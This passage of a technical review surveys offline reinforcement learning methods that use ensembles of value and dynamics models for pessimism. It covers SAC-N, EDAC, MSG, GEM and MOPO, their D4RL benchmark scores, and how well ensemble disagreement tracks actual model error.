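The variance describes the error for a typical action, but a policy searches for actions with high scores. Suppose a system considers $K$ candidates and picks the one with the highest mean score. Let $z_i$ be the error of the mean for candidate $i$, and assume that these errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any positive number $\lambda$, a standard argument gives

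$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i z_i\big]\;\le\;\frac{\log K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

Minimizing the right-hand side over $\lambda$ gives $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. This is an upper bound on how much the selected candidate's score exceeds its true value on average, apart from any constant offset shared by all candidates.

The expected loss in true value, compared with the best of the $K$ candidates, is at most twice as large, $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The selected candidate scored at least as high as the truly best one, so its error must exceed the best one's error by at least the difference in their true values. That difference is therefore at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors among all the candidates. The largest and smallest errors each contribute at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ to this gap on average.

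The bound grows slowly with $K$. For $v=1$ it is 2.1 with 10 candidates, 3.0 with 100 and 4.3 with 10,000. It is somewhat loose for small $K$, since the largest of ten independent normal errors averages about 1.5, but the largest such error does grow at the same rate as the bound as $K$ increases. Afrin and Shihab claim this rate only for the largest error. The actual loss also depends on how the candidates' true values differ.

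Ensembles reduce the bound by reducing $v$. With 100 candidates and an error variance of 1 for each member, the bound on how far a single model overrates its choice is 3.0. Five members with independent errors reduce it to 1.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce it only to 2.4, and infinitely many would still leave it at 2.1. That remainder comes from the error the members share, which a penalty on disagreement cannot remove either, because shared error does not affect how much the members disagree.

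The candidates must also come from a fixed source for which the assumption about errors holds. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to a search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if each new candidate's error still averages zero and keeps the same tails, given the search's history. Training a policy against a value model can easily break this condition. Each update moves the policy towards actions with higher estimates, including actions the model overrates, so the errors for the policy's proposed actions may no longer average zero.

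## Benchmark experiments with ensembles of value models

Ordinary neural ensembles lack the guarantee that a proven penalty provides, so the case for them rests largely on experiments. Most of these use D4RL, a public collection of recorded data from simulated control tasks. An algorithm trains on the records alone. The researchers then run the finished policy in the simulator and convert the total reward it collects, called its return, into a score:

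$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}.$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and a trained expert scores 100, though a learned policy can beat the expert.

In the locomotion tasks, three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) have to move forward. Each has several datasets. Random data come from a policy that acts at random, expert data from a trained expert, and medium data from a policy about a third as good as the expert. Replay data contain an agent's experience during training. The medium datasets are a useful test of improvement because a method that only imitates them can't score close to 100.

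### Training towards the lowest estimate

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, started from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains two value networks and a policy. Their SAC-N uses $N$ value networks instead of two and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of records. For each one, the current policy proposes an action $a'$ in the next situation.
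2. Compute all $N$ estimates for $a'$ and keep the lowest. The target is the recorded reward plus the discounted lowest estimate, with a small bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.
3. Move every network's estimate for the recorded action towards this one target.
4. Adjust the policy towards actions whose lowest estimate is higher.

Slowly updated copies of the networks supply the estimates in step 2, which keeps training stable.

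No step computes the disagreement, but taking the minimum penalizes it anyway. If the estimates behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j Q_j\big]\;\approx\; m-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The multiple of $\sigma$ is about 0.60 for $N=2$, 1.56 for $N=10$ and 3.03 for $N=500$. (Two particular estimates always lie exactly one of their own standard deviations from their mean, but that standard deviation is usually smaller than $\sigma$.) Extra networks therefore buy caution very slowly. Going from 10 to 500 only doubles the multiple.

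An and colleagues checked which actions are penalized. They trained ten networks on HalfCheetah's medium data and compared the value estimates for actions from the policy that had produced the data with those for actions drawn uniformly at random. Throughout training, the estimates for random actions had a larger spread and a much larger gap between the mean and the minimum. Adding networks widened the difference. The result is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy, since most random actions are far from anything in the data, while a policy that improves in small steps first reaches actions just outside it.

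SAC-N averaged 84.5 over 18 locomotion datasets, compared with 16.2 for ordinary SAC with two networks and 49.9 for plain imitation of the recorded actions. The strongest earlier method, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), averaged 73.7 when An and colleagues ran it. CQL lowers the value estimates of actions the policy favors and raises those of recorded actions, whether or not any models disagree. SAC-N's policies also chose actions farther from the recorded ones than CQL's did, as an ensemble is supposed to allow.

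On Hopper's medium dataset, SAC with two networks scored 0.8 and SAC-N scored 100.3. SAC-N needed 500 networks to reach that score, but ten were enough for every HalfCheetah dataset.

### Why one task needed 500 networks

An and colleagues traced the problem to the networks' gradients. A value network's gradient at an action shows which small change to the action would raise the estimate fastest. All the networks fit the same records, so they roughly agree about the value of a recorded action $a$. How much they disagree a short distance away depends on their gradients. After a step of length $k$ in direction $w$, the variance of their estimates is approximately

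$$k^2\,w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Var}(\nabla_a Q_j)\,w.$$

If the gradients are nearly parallel, there is a direction in which this variance is tiny.

Suppose an action is described by two numbers, east and north, and five networks have gradients of length 1 that point 20° and 10° south of east, due east, and 10° and 20° north of east. Moving one unit north leaves the average estimate unchanged and produces a spread of 0.24. Moving one unit east raises the average by 0.97 and produces a spread of only 0.025, so even a penalty of three times the spread removes just 0.08 of the rise. If that rise is an error, all five networks share it. Their estimates differ least in the direction where they rise fastest, so the penalty is weakest where the policy is most strongly drawn.

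Adding networks increases the multiple applied to this small spread, but it takes a lot of computation. An and colleagues' second method, Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), makes the gradients differ instead. It adds a term to the training loss that measures the cosine similarity between every pair of gradients at the recorded actions, and a weight $\eta$ sets how strongly training reduces this similarity. If the five gradients in the example were spaced evenly around a circle, a unit step in any direction would leave the average estimate unchanged and produce a spread of 0.71.

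Ideally, training would maximize the variance in whichever direction has the least, but An and colleagues found that this took too much computation. They instead maximize the total variance over all directions, which for gradients of length 1 equals 1 minus the squared length of the average gradient. This total can be at its maximum even when one direction has no variance. If half the gradients pointed east and half west, for example, the networks would still agree completely about steps north. The damage would probably be limited, because the estimates would not rise to the north either.

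EDAC needed 10 to 50 networks on the locomotion tasks, about a tenth as many as SAC-N in the hardest cases, and its average score was 85.2. On Hopper's medium data, adding the diversity term with $\eta=1$ to an ensemble of 50 networks raised the score from 7.3 to 101.6. Too much diversity hurt performance, however. On Hopper's medium-replay data, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 5 cut the score from 101.0 to 20.6.

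Simply forcing the networks to disagree does not work. An and colleagues rewarded a larger spread of values at recorded actions on Walker2d's expert data. Depending on the strength of the reward, the estimates either exploded or became far too low, and the raw return never exceeded 511, against 5,236 for EDAC. At the strongest setting, the spread was 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones, compared with 1.2 and 10.5 for EDAC. The difference in spread between recorded and random actions matters more than the overall amount of disagreement. EDAC preserves this difference because it changes the slopes and leaves the values at recorded actions in agreement.

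EDAC reduced computation time by less than it reduced the number of networks, because a graphics processor evaluates many small networks in parallel. On Hopper's medium data, 1,000 training steps took 44 seconds for SAC-N with 500 networks, 31 for EDAC and 38 for CQL. EDAC used 1.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 5.1 for SAC-N.

Results were weaker on a simulated robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom. Trained on only 5,000 recorded steps of people manipulating a pen, SAC-N scored 9.5, while plain imitation scored 25.8. EDAC reached 52.1, close to CQL's published 55.8. On the hammer and relocation tasks, nearly every method scored close to zero.

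### Lowering the estimates of sampled actions

SAC-N and EDAC change the estimates for unsupported actions only indirectly, by training the networks on recorded actions. Pessimistic Bootstrapping (PBRL) also trains on unsupported actions. For a recorded action, it subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's spread from the estimated value of the next action, as a lower bound score would. It then samples more actions from the current policy. Many of these never appear in the data and so have no recorded outcome, so PBRL uses the network's own estimate minus another multiple of the spread as the training target. The estimate therefore barely changes when the networks agree. If a network's estimate for a sampled action is 8, the spread is 2 and the multiplier is 1, the target is 6.

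This makes PBRL more selective than CQL, which lowers estimates whether or not the networks agree on them. PBRL is also slower than CQL. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that PBRL takes 103 seconds per 1,000 training steps on Hopper, while CQL takes 32 on the same hardware. The paper attributes the difference to PBRL's separate networks, its sampled actions and the fixed random prior networks it adds for diversity. PBRL averaged 74.4 over 15 locomotion datasets.

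### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N and EDAC train all their networks on a shared target that already includes the pessimism. This can turn a penalty into a bonus, as noted in the earlier discussion of decision rules. Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the reason by studying ensembles of infinitely wide networks, whose training has an exact mathematical description.

Their theorem compares training with shared targets to training with independent targets. With shared targets, every member learns from the recorded reward plus a discounted next-step value, which is the ensemble's mean estimate for the next action minus the spread. With independent targets, each member uses only its own estimate for the next action, and the algorithm subtracts the spread once, after training. Both procedures give the same estimates before any penalty, so they differ only in the penalties.

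The matrix $C$ describes how training generalizes. Each entry gives the change in the prediction for one next action when the target for one recorded action rises by 1. The matrix

$$B=1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots+\gamma^tC^t$$

adds up these effects over $t$ further rounds of updating the targets, with 1 standing for the identity matrix. Finally, $d_i$ is the part of member $i$'s random starting predictions that remains at the next actions after one round of fitting the records. Apart from terms that vanish as training continues, the penalties are

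$$\text{independent: }\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(B\,d_i)^2\big]},\qquad \text{shared: }B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[d_i^2\big]},$$

where the squares and roots apply to each entry separately.

The independent penalty is the square root of an average square, so it can't be negative. The shared penalty multiplies positive spreads by $B$, which can have negative entries. A negative entry means that lowering the target in one place raises the prediction in another, as happens when a line pivots around a fixed point.

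Suppose the relevant row of $B$ is $(1,\,-0.5)$ and the remaining spreads at two next actions are 1 and 4. The shared penalty for the first action is $1\times1-0.5\times4=-1$, and subtracting it raises the estimate by 1. If the two remainders are independent, the penalty with independent targets is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}=2.24$. The large spread at the second action therefore makes the first action more attractive under the shared penalty but less attractive with independent targets.

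The 221 failures in 1,000 simulations came from linear models, for which the same formulas hold. Each simulation had only 25 records, with 30 numbers describing a situation and 30 an action. Ghasemipour and colleagues excluded runs in which the estimates could diverge, then counted a run as a failure if at least one action received a bonus. The count shows that the failure is easy to produce, but it is little evidence of how often the failure occurs in a real dataset.

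A second artificial example illustrates that independent targets also carry uncertainty backwards through time. At each step, the policy moves a point 0.1 to the right along a line from −1 to 1, and the reward lies near the right-hand end. The records contain nothing between −0.33 and 0.33. Estimates should therefore be uncertain to the left of this gap, where the policy still has to cross it, and fairly certain to the right. Sixty-four networks with independent targets produced this pattern.

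The theory does not fully explain that success. When Ghasemipour and colleagues widened the networks under the parameterization their theorem assumes, the spreads shrank and the useful pattern disappeared, but a different parameterization preserved it. The theorem convincingly supports the sign of the penalty but does not establish that the spread among practical networks has the right size.

### Results in the mazes

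Ghasemipour and colleagues used independent targets in a method called Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG). It trains separate networks and moves the policy towards actions with a higher lower bound score, in which $\beta$ multiplies the spread. They mostly used $\beta=4$ or $\beta=8$. By the formula for SAC-N, matching $\beta=4$ by taking the minimum would take about 19,000 networks.

The hardest tests were D4RL's ant mazes. The policy must learn to move a four-legged robot from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner, using recordings of the robot running along arbitrary paths. The only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal, so the method has to combine parts of different recorded paths and propagate the goal's value back through many steps. An error in one value estimate can spread just as far. The score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

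| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), the previous leader, learns its values without evaluating actions that were not in the recorded data. MSG nearly doubled IQL's score on one large maze and beat it by about 24 points on the other. MSG's success depended on its choice of targets. Versions with shared targets differed from MSG by two lines of code, but they failed completely in the mazes with either 4 or 64 networks.

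Shared targets hurt performance less on the locomotion tasks. With four networks, a shared minimum matched MSG, while a shared "mean minus spread" did worse than a single network. Increasing the ensemble to 64 networks made the shared minimum perform much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. This seems to conflict with SAC-N's high scores. Part of the explanation may be that 64 networks suit few tasks, since SAC-N's best ensemble size ranges from 10 for HalfCheetah to 500 for some Hopper data.

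MSG's results also depended on ensemble size in some tasks. Going from 4 to 64 networks made no noticeable difference in locomotion, where the data resemble demonstrations to imitate. In the large mazes, performance rose steadily as the ensemble grew from 1 network to 4, 16 and 64. Small ensembles could still do well there, but they were more sensitive to the other settings.

### When the spread needs help

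MSG has an optional second penalty, modelled on CQL, that raises the value estimates of recorded actions and lowers those of the policy's actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues found it necessary for narrow data, such as records from an expert alone, which contain few bad actions. They also found it necessary for unstable dynamics, as with Hopper and Walker2d, where a small deviation can make the robot fall.

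Of MSG's six ant-maze scores with 64 networks (the four above and two from a smaller maze), only the 72.6 came from disagreement alone. The other five also used the extra penalty at some strength. But too large an extra penalty hurt performance, and ensembles of several networks generally did better with none than with too much.

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* with a method called SCORE. They found that the ensemble alone did not produce good enough uncertainty estimates. SCORE trains each value network towards its own target, after subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's spread from that target. Early in training, the networks have learned so little that their spread is not yet a useful warning, and the policy can drift to overrated actions. SCORE therefore adds a penalty for departing from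 the recorded actions and gradually reduces it towards zero. At first the penalty keeps the policy where the networks can learn reliable values, and later the pessimistic estimates guide it.

### Cheaper ensembles

Separate networks are expensive. On one graphics processor, MSG with 64 of them trained at 11% of the speed of a single network. With four it ran at 64%, which was still faster than CQL at 27%. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three cheaper designs from other areas of machine learning:

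- A multi-head ensemble shares all layers except the last.
- A multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) network takes several copies of the input and returns one prediction for each.
- A batch ensemble shares one matrix of weights per layer and gives each member two short vectors that rescale its rows and columns.

With 64 members, the multi-head version ran at 88% of the speed of a single network. Of the three designs, batch ensembles did best on locomotion. In the mazes, all three failed with most settings. A plausible reason is that shared weights push the members towards the same errors, although the experiments did not measure this.

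The rank-one MIMO network, posted in February 2026 under a 2024 journal identifier, is close to a batch ensemble. In each layer, member $k$ uses the weights

$$W_k=W\circ(v_k s_k^{\top}),$$

where all members share $W$, the vectors $v_k$ and $s_k$ belong to one member, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate networks need 655,360 weights. The shared design needs 70,656. The members' vectors start with random signs, which makes the members differ without an extra diversity term.

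Training uses SAC-N's shared minimum and a term that makes recorded actions more likely under the policy. The method took 18 seconds per 1,000 steps on Hopper, less than a fifth of PBRL's time, and averaged 83.6 on 15 locomotion datasets. EDAC averaged 71.2 in the paper's experiments, but with only ten networks. An and colleagues had used 50 on Hopper, and their own EDAC scores on the same 15 datasets average 82.9. The method therefore scores only negligibly higher than a properly sized ensemble, but it does save computation. The experiments did not include the mazes, where Ghasemipour and colleagues' similar design had failed.

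### Worst cases that fit together

SAC-N takes the minimum for each action separately, so the combined estimates may not match those of any single model. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One model rates them 10 and 2, and the other rates them 2 and 10. The lowest estimate for each action is 2, so SAC-N values the policy at 2. Yet both models value it at 6, since they disagree only about which action is better.

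*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) addresses this with a method called ERSAC. It replaces the separate minima with a set of plausible value combinations and rates the policy by the worst combination in the set. SAC-N corresponds to a box that allows every mixture of high and low values. A tighter set, the convex hull, contains only the members' own combinations and blends of them, and it gives 6 in the example. A third option is an ellipsoid built from the members' mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For a policy that picks actions with probabilities $\pi$, its worst case is

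$$\pi^{\top}\mu-\Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^{\top}\Sigma\,\pi},$$

where $\Upsilon$ is the ellipsoid's radius. This is a lower bound score for the policy's whole mix of actions, so disagreements that cancel out within the mix carry no penalty.

The gains were largest when data were scarce. In RiverSwim, a small artificial problem, an ellipsoid covering 90% of the members scored 60 with ten records per situation, against 47 for SAC-N. With a thousand per situation, the scores were 100 and 99. In a simulated lunar landing with 1,000 recorded steps, the ellipsoid scored 97 and SAC-N 69. However, SAC-N did slightly better on a machine-replacement problem with a medium-sized dataset, scoring 97 against 95.

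Covering 90% of the members worked better than covering all of them, probably because it ignored the occasional extreme network. ERSAC can also replace the ensemble with a single network that produces many value estimates from random inputs, and this version performed as well as the ensemble in the lunar landing task. All these tests involved choosing among a few discrete actions, so they do not show how ERSAC would perform on D4RL's continuous robot controls.

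### Pessimism at the moment of choice

The methods above build caution into training, so changing the degree of caution normally requires retraining. *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the lower bound only when the finished system has to act. It first trains an ensemble of value models much as IQL does, along with a policy that can represent several distinct options and a separate model of how likely each action is under the recorded behavior. Representing several options matters when the records contain different good solutions. For example, if some recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that can represent only one central choice may steer into the obstacle.

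For each decision, GEM proposes about a thousand candidate actions and gives each the score

$$\text{mean}-\lambda\times\text{spread}+w\times\text{relative support}.$$

Relative support measures how typical the candidate is of the records, compared with the other candidates in that situation. GEM takes the candidate with the highest score. An engineer can change $\lambda$, $w$ or the number of candidates without retraining. Scoring 2,048 candidates took 1.33 milliseconds, compared with 1.25 milliseconds for one, but memory use roughly quadrupled. GEM leaves the penalty out of the training targets, so the penalty cannot turn into a bonus there, as it can with shared targets.

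More candidates also give an overrated action more chances to be chosen. Wang and colleagues tested the two safeguards by removing each in turn with 1,024 candidates. Without the support term, GEM more often picked actions that were unusual in the records. Without the penalty on disagreement, scores could fall and choices could move away from the typical recorded actions, but the share of very unusual choices rose less than it did without the support term. The disagreement penalty evidently did not replace a direct measure of support.

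GEM improved on IQL's average by 8 points in locomotion and 9 in the ant mazes, though the gain came from the whole system, not just the lower bound. On one large maze, GEM scored 37.3 to IQL's 42.0, and Wang and colleagues note that better selection among candidates does not solve the problem of joining journeys together.

### Scores as of March 2026

Wang and colleagues also compared 13 methods, and the averages below come from their results. ReBRAC penalizes the policy for departing from recorded actions. FQL trains a flexible generative model of actions. The comparison has no locomotion or point-maze scores for FQL. In the point mazes, a moving point replaces the ant.

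| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | Ant mazes (6) | Point mazes (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | 83.5 | 0.0 | 141.3 |
| EDAC | 92.9 | 0.0 | 82.6 |
| GEM | 89.7 | 66.3 | 88.9 |
| IQL | 81.6 | 57.2 | 46.2 |
| ReBRAC | 89.7 | 78.4 | 96.8 |
| FQL | – | 83.5 | – |

EDAC, from 2021, still leads in locomotion but scores zero on every ant maze. SAC-N has the best average in the point mazes and also scores zero in the ant mazes. These zeros are consistent with Ghasemipour and colleagues' finding that shared targets fail in the ant mazes, but they could have another cause. The comparison omits MSG, whose six ant-maze scores from 2022 average 83.6, about the same as FQL, though the dataset versions may differ.

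Scores for the same method also vary between reports. SAC-N scores 40.8 on Hopper's medium data in this comparison, but An and colleagues reported 100.3. They trained for three million steps, while the comparison used one million, which may account for part of the gap. A difference of a few points between methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### High returns and accurate uncertainty

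A return measures the results of the actions a policy took. It does not directly show whether the ensemble's spread matched the size of its errors, and a policy can get a high return even when the spread is badly wrong.

Suppose all the models correctly value a recorded action near 5, with a spread of 0.1, while an unsupported action has an estimate of 8 and a spread of 1. With $\beta=4$, their lower bound scores are 4.6 and 4, so the policy takes the recorded action. This is the right decision if the unsupported action is really worth 2, even though its estimate was wrong by six times the spread. If it is really worth 9, the policy has missed a better action, but the return is still 5, and the benchmark does not record what the rejected action would have earned.

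Tuning $\beta$ also hides errors in the scale of the spread. If every spread were ten times smaller and $\beta$ ten times larger, the policy and its return would not change, but the spreads would imply errors a tenth the size. Ghasemipour and colleagues report each method's score at its best settings. Their preferred multiples of 4 and 8 are hard to interpret as literal numbers of standard deviations. If an error were normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the spread, an estimate would be too high by more than four spreads only about once in 30,000 cases. Either the spread understated the real errors or the tasks rewarded far more caution than the errors required, and we can't tell which from the return.

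A penalty may also work simply by keeping the policy near the data. EDAC makes this explanation quite plausible, since its diversity term forces disagreement to grow with distance from recorded actions, at a rate that depends on $\eta$. This would discourage risky departures from the data even if disagreement were unrelated to the error at any particular action. MSG's extra constraint, SCORE's fading imitation term and GEM's support model contribute to returns in similar ways.

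A low return also doesn't prove that the uncertainty estimates were poor. In the example of the point moving along a line, shared targets gave lower bounds that looked about as good as those from independent targets, but shared targets failed completely in the ant mazes. To find out whether disagreement tracks error, researchers have to measure both for the same actions.

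## Measurements of disagreement against actual error

To compare disagreement with error, researchers need to know the true outcomes of actions. A benchmark's simulator can provide these by placing a robot in a chosen situation, applying an action and returning what happens next. Researchers then compare that outcome with the ensemble's prediction. Medical records don't let researchers test chosen actions this way, because nobody can return a patient to an earlier condition and try another dose.

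How much simulation the check needs depends on what the ensemble predicts. Checking a prediction of the next situation takes one simulated step. Checking a Q-value means running the policy from that action to the end of the episode and adding up the discounted rewards, and repeating this several times if chance affects the outcome. The result applies only to that policy, which keeps changing during training.

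### Rank correlation, linear correlation and coverage

Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same actions, one by disagreement and one by error. With $n$ actions and no ties it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between action $i$'s positions in the two orderings. It is 1 if the orderings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

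Linear correlation, written $r$, is the covariance of disagreement and error divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 only if error rises in a straight line with disagreement.

Interval coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside an interval built from the disagreement, such as the mean estimate plus or minus twice the spread. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the spread, that interval would contain the true value about 95% of the time.

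Suppose five actions have spreads of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their estimates are wrong by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but the linear correlation is only about 0.725 because the last error is so large. Intervals extending two spreads either side of each estimate cover four of the five true values. Dividing every spread by ten leaves both correlations unchanged but reduces coverage to zero. Coverage is also easy to inflate, since an interval of plus or minus 1,000 around every estimate would cover all five true values without distinguishing between the actions.

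A filter that discards the tenth of the actions with the largest spread only needs the spread to rank the actions well by error. The lower bound score subtracts a multiple of the spread from a value, so it also needs the spread to be proportional to the error. An engineer can tune the multiplier, but no single multiplier suits both the first four actions, whose errors equal their spread, and the fifth, whose error is twenty times its spread.

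### Ensembles of dynamics models

Errors are easiest to measure for dynamics models, learned simulators that take a situation and an action and predict the next situation and usually the reward. An offline learner can train several of them on the records and then generate simulated runs, often only a few steps long, that start from recorded situations and follow the current policy. The policy trains on both these runs and the records.

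If a dynamics model wrongly predicts that an odd leg movement sends the robot flying forward, training will steer the policy towards that movement. Two methods from 2020 try to prevent this. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model seems unreliable. In MOReL's theory, a simulated run enters a permanently bad state if the model's error is too large.

The theories behind MOPO and MOReL both use the distance between the learned and the true dynamics. Nobody can compute that distance from records alone, so both methods use a substitute. Each member of the ensemble predicts an average next situation and how much random noise surrounds it. MOPO uses the largest noise that any member predicts, so its penalty doesn't measure disagreement. MOReL uses the largest distance between any two members' predicted averages.

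*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared these two penalties with four others computed from the same kind of ensemble. Two are the standard deviation and variance of the combined prediction, which include both the members' disagreement and their average predicted noise. The other two use the members' full probability distributions. Log-likelihood variance measures how much the members' log-probabilities vary for a next situation drawn from one of them. Leave-one-out divergence measures how far one random member's distribution is from the combined distribution of the rest.

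The simulated robots are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Any noise that an ensemble member predicts therefore reflects something it failed to learn. In a hospital, where outcomes depend partly on chance, predicted noise would be a much less reliable sign of error.

### Two tests against the true simulator

In their first test, Lu and colleagues trained dynamics models on one D4RL dataset and evaluated them on datasets that different policies had produced for the same robot. In the second test, which is closer to what goes wrong in practice, they trained policies inside the models with no penalty and selected the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They generated runs in the models with these policies, then loaded each situation and action into the true simulator to find the true next situation. Both tests measure error as the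 mean squared difference between the predicted and the true next situation.

The table gives rank correlations with this error, averaged over datasets.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | Hopper, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploited models | Hopper, exploited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
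| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The first row is good evidence that an ensemble's spread can rank its errors. If spread and error followed a joint normal distribution after a suitable change of scale, a rank correlation of 0.82 would mean that the spread puts two randomly chosen cases in the right order 81% of the time. A correlation of 0.61 would mean 72%, and chance would give 50%. The drop to 0.61 is worrying because it occurs on the cases a penalty is meant to catch. Lu and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for penalties that better detect the errors arising in this kind of training. However, the correlation doesn't drop on Hopper, so exploitation doesn't always make the warning less reliable.

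The standard deviation includes both disagreement and predicted noise, and the table doesn't show that disagreement is what makes it track actual error. MOPO's penalty, which is predicted noise alone, comes within 0.08 of the standard deviation in every test, and MOReL's penalty, which is pure disagreement, comes within 0.04. Disagreement and predicted noise each seem to be informative, and they probably rise and fall together.

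The measures in the bottom two rows use the same members' outputs but are close to useless in several tests. Lu and colleagues suggest that log-likelihoods are very sensitive to the quality of each member's estimated distribution, and that leave-one-out divergence suits the smaller datasets of online learning, for which it was designed. The usefulness of an ensemble's uncertainty therefore depends on how it is summarized, and a poor summary can lose a signal that a simple standard deviation picks up.

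The ensemble's standard deviation predicts the rank of an error better than its size. Its linear correlations with squared error were 0.64 and 0.56 on other policies' data, and 0.52 and 0.55 on the exploited models. A correlation of 0.52 means a straight-line fit accounts for about 27% of the variation in squared error. Adding ensemble members did not reliably improve the correlations. The best number of members depended on the robot, the data and the penalty, and a larger ensemble sometimes improved the rank correlation while reducing the linear one.

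The size of the penalty also affected the policies' returns. On Hopper, penalizing by the variance never produced high scores, although the standard deviation did well and the two had almost the same rank correlations. A spread 10 times as large gives a variance 100 times as large, so the variance penalizes the most doubtful actions much more heavily. On HalfCheetah, the variance did better. When Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the penalty and its settings for each of 12 datasets, it selected one of these two measures nine times and MOPO's penalty three times. The search used scores from the true simulator, which a real offline learner wouldn't have.

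### Model error and distance from the data

Disagreement is supposed to reveal actions that the records don't cover. To test this, Lu and colleagues measured the distance from the situation and action at every step in the exploited runs to the nearest recorded pair. They then tested how well each penalty identified the 10% of steps farthest from the data and, separately, the 10% with the largest model error.

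The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen step from the target group gets a higher penalty than a randomly chosen step from outside it. For the ensemble standard deviation, the AUC was 0.90 for model error and 0.79 for distance. For the top 1%, the figures were 0.93 and 0.90, so the gap narrowed from 0.11 to 0.03.

A step can therefore be far from the data and still have a small spread. This is sometimes desirable, because the physical laws that govern a robot's leg also hold for movements nobody recorded, and a model that has learned them can predict such movements correctly. A penalty on disagreement allows these movements, whereas a penalty on distance would not, and Lu and colleagues think this may be why learning inside dynamics models works as well as it does. They also mention a less welcome possibility, that neural networks can map distant inputs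 to nearly the same internal representation as familiar ones. The members then agree even if they have not learned the dynamics there. The AUC for model error suggests that this was not the usual case on these two robots, but it can't rule it out for any particular action.

The AUC also makes a detector of rare events look better than it is. The standard deviation had an average precision of 0.25 at detecting the worst 1% of model errors. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. Random alarms would score about 0.01, so 0.25 is a large improvement, but most of the alarms would still be false. For example, if 100 steps in 10,000 are bad, a threshold that catches 80 of them and flags 5% of the others raises 495 false alarms.

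Model errors also came in spikes during a simulated run rather than building up steadily, and after a spike the run could return to situations that the model predicted well. A penalty that catches the spikes makes longer runs practical. Lu and colleagues extended the runs from at most 5 steps in MOPO to 20, penalized the standard deviation and tuned the penalty's weight automatically. This single setup averaged 49.0 on the D4RL locomotion tasks, 43% higher than MOPO with settings chosen separately for each robot.

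### When the dynamics model is perfect

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator and kept everything else the same, including the short simulated runs. The penalty became zero because there was no model error left to penalize, and performance collapsed on most datasets. If these penalties guard against model error, the replacement should only have helped.

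Each average below covers three datasets. The penalized method is MOBILE, one of the strongest of its kind. With the true simulator, any method that penalizes only dynamics uncertainty would get the same scores as MOBILE, because all such penalties are zero there. RAVL is Sims and colleagues' own method.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
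|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

The cause lies in the value model. Suppose the records contain positions from 0 to 10 on a line, each step moves the robot by at most 1, and every simulated run lasts three steps. The robot can get past 12 only on the third step. A run that ends at 13 produces the record "moved from 12 to 13", so the training target for position 12 uses the estimated value of position 13. But no run continues from 13, so training never corrects that estimate. If it is too high, the error spreads to the estimates for 12 and then 11, and the policy starts steering the robot toward 13. More simulated runs don't help because they all stop at the same limit.

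Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. The failure closely resembles the earlier problem of unsupported actions, but here the value model has no training data for whole situations.

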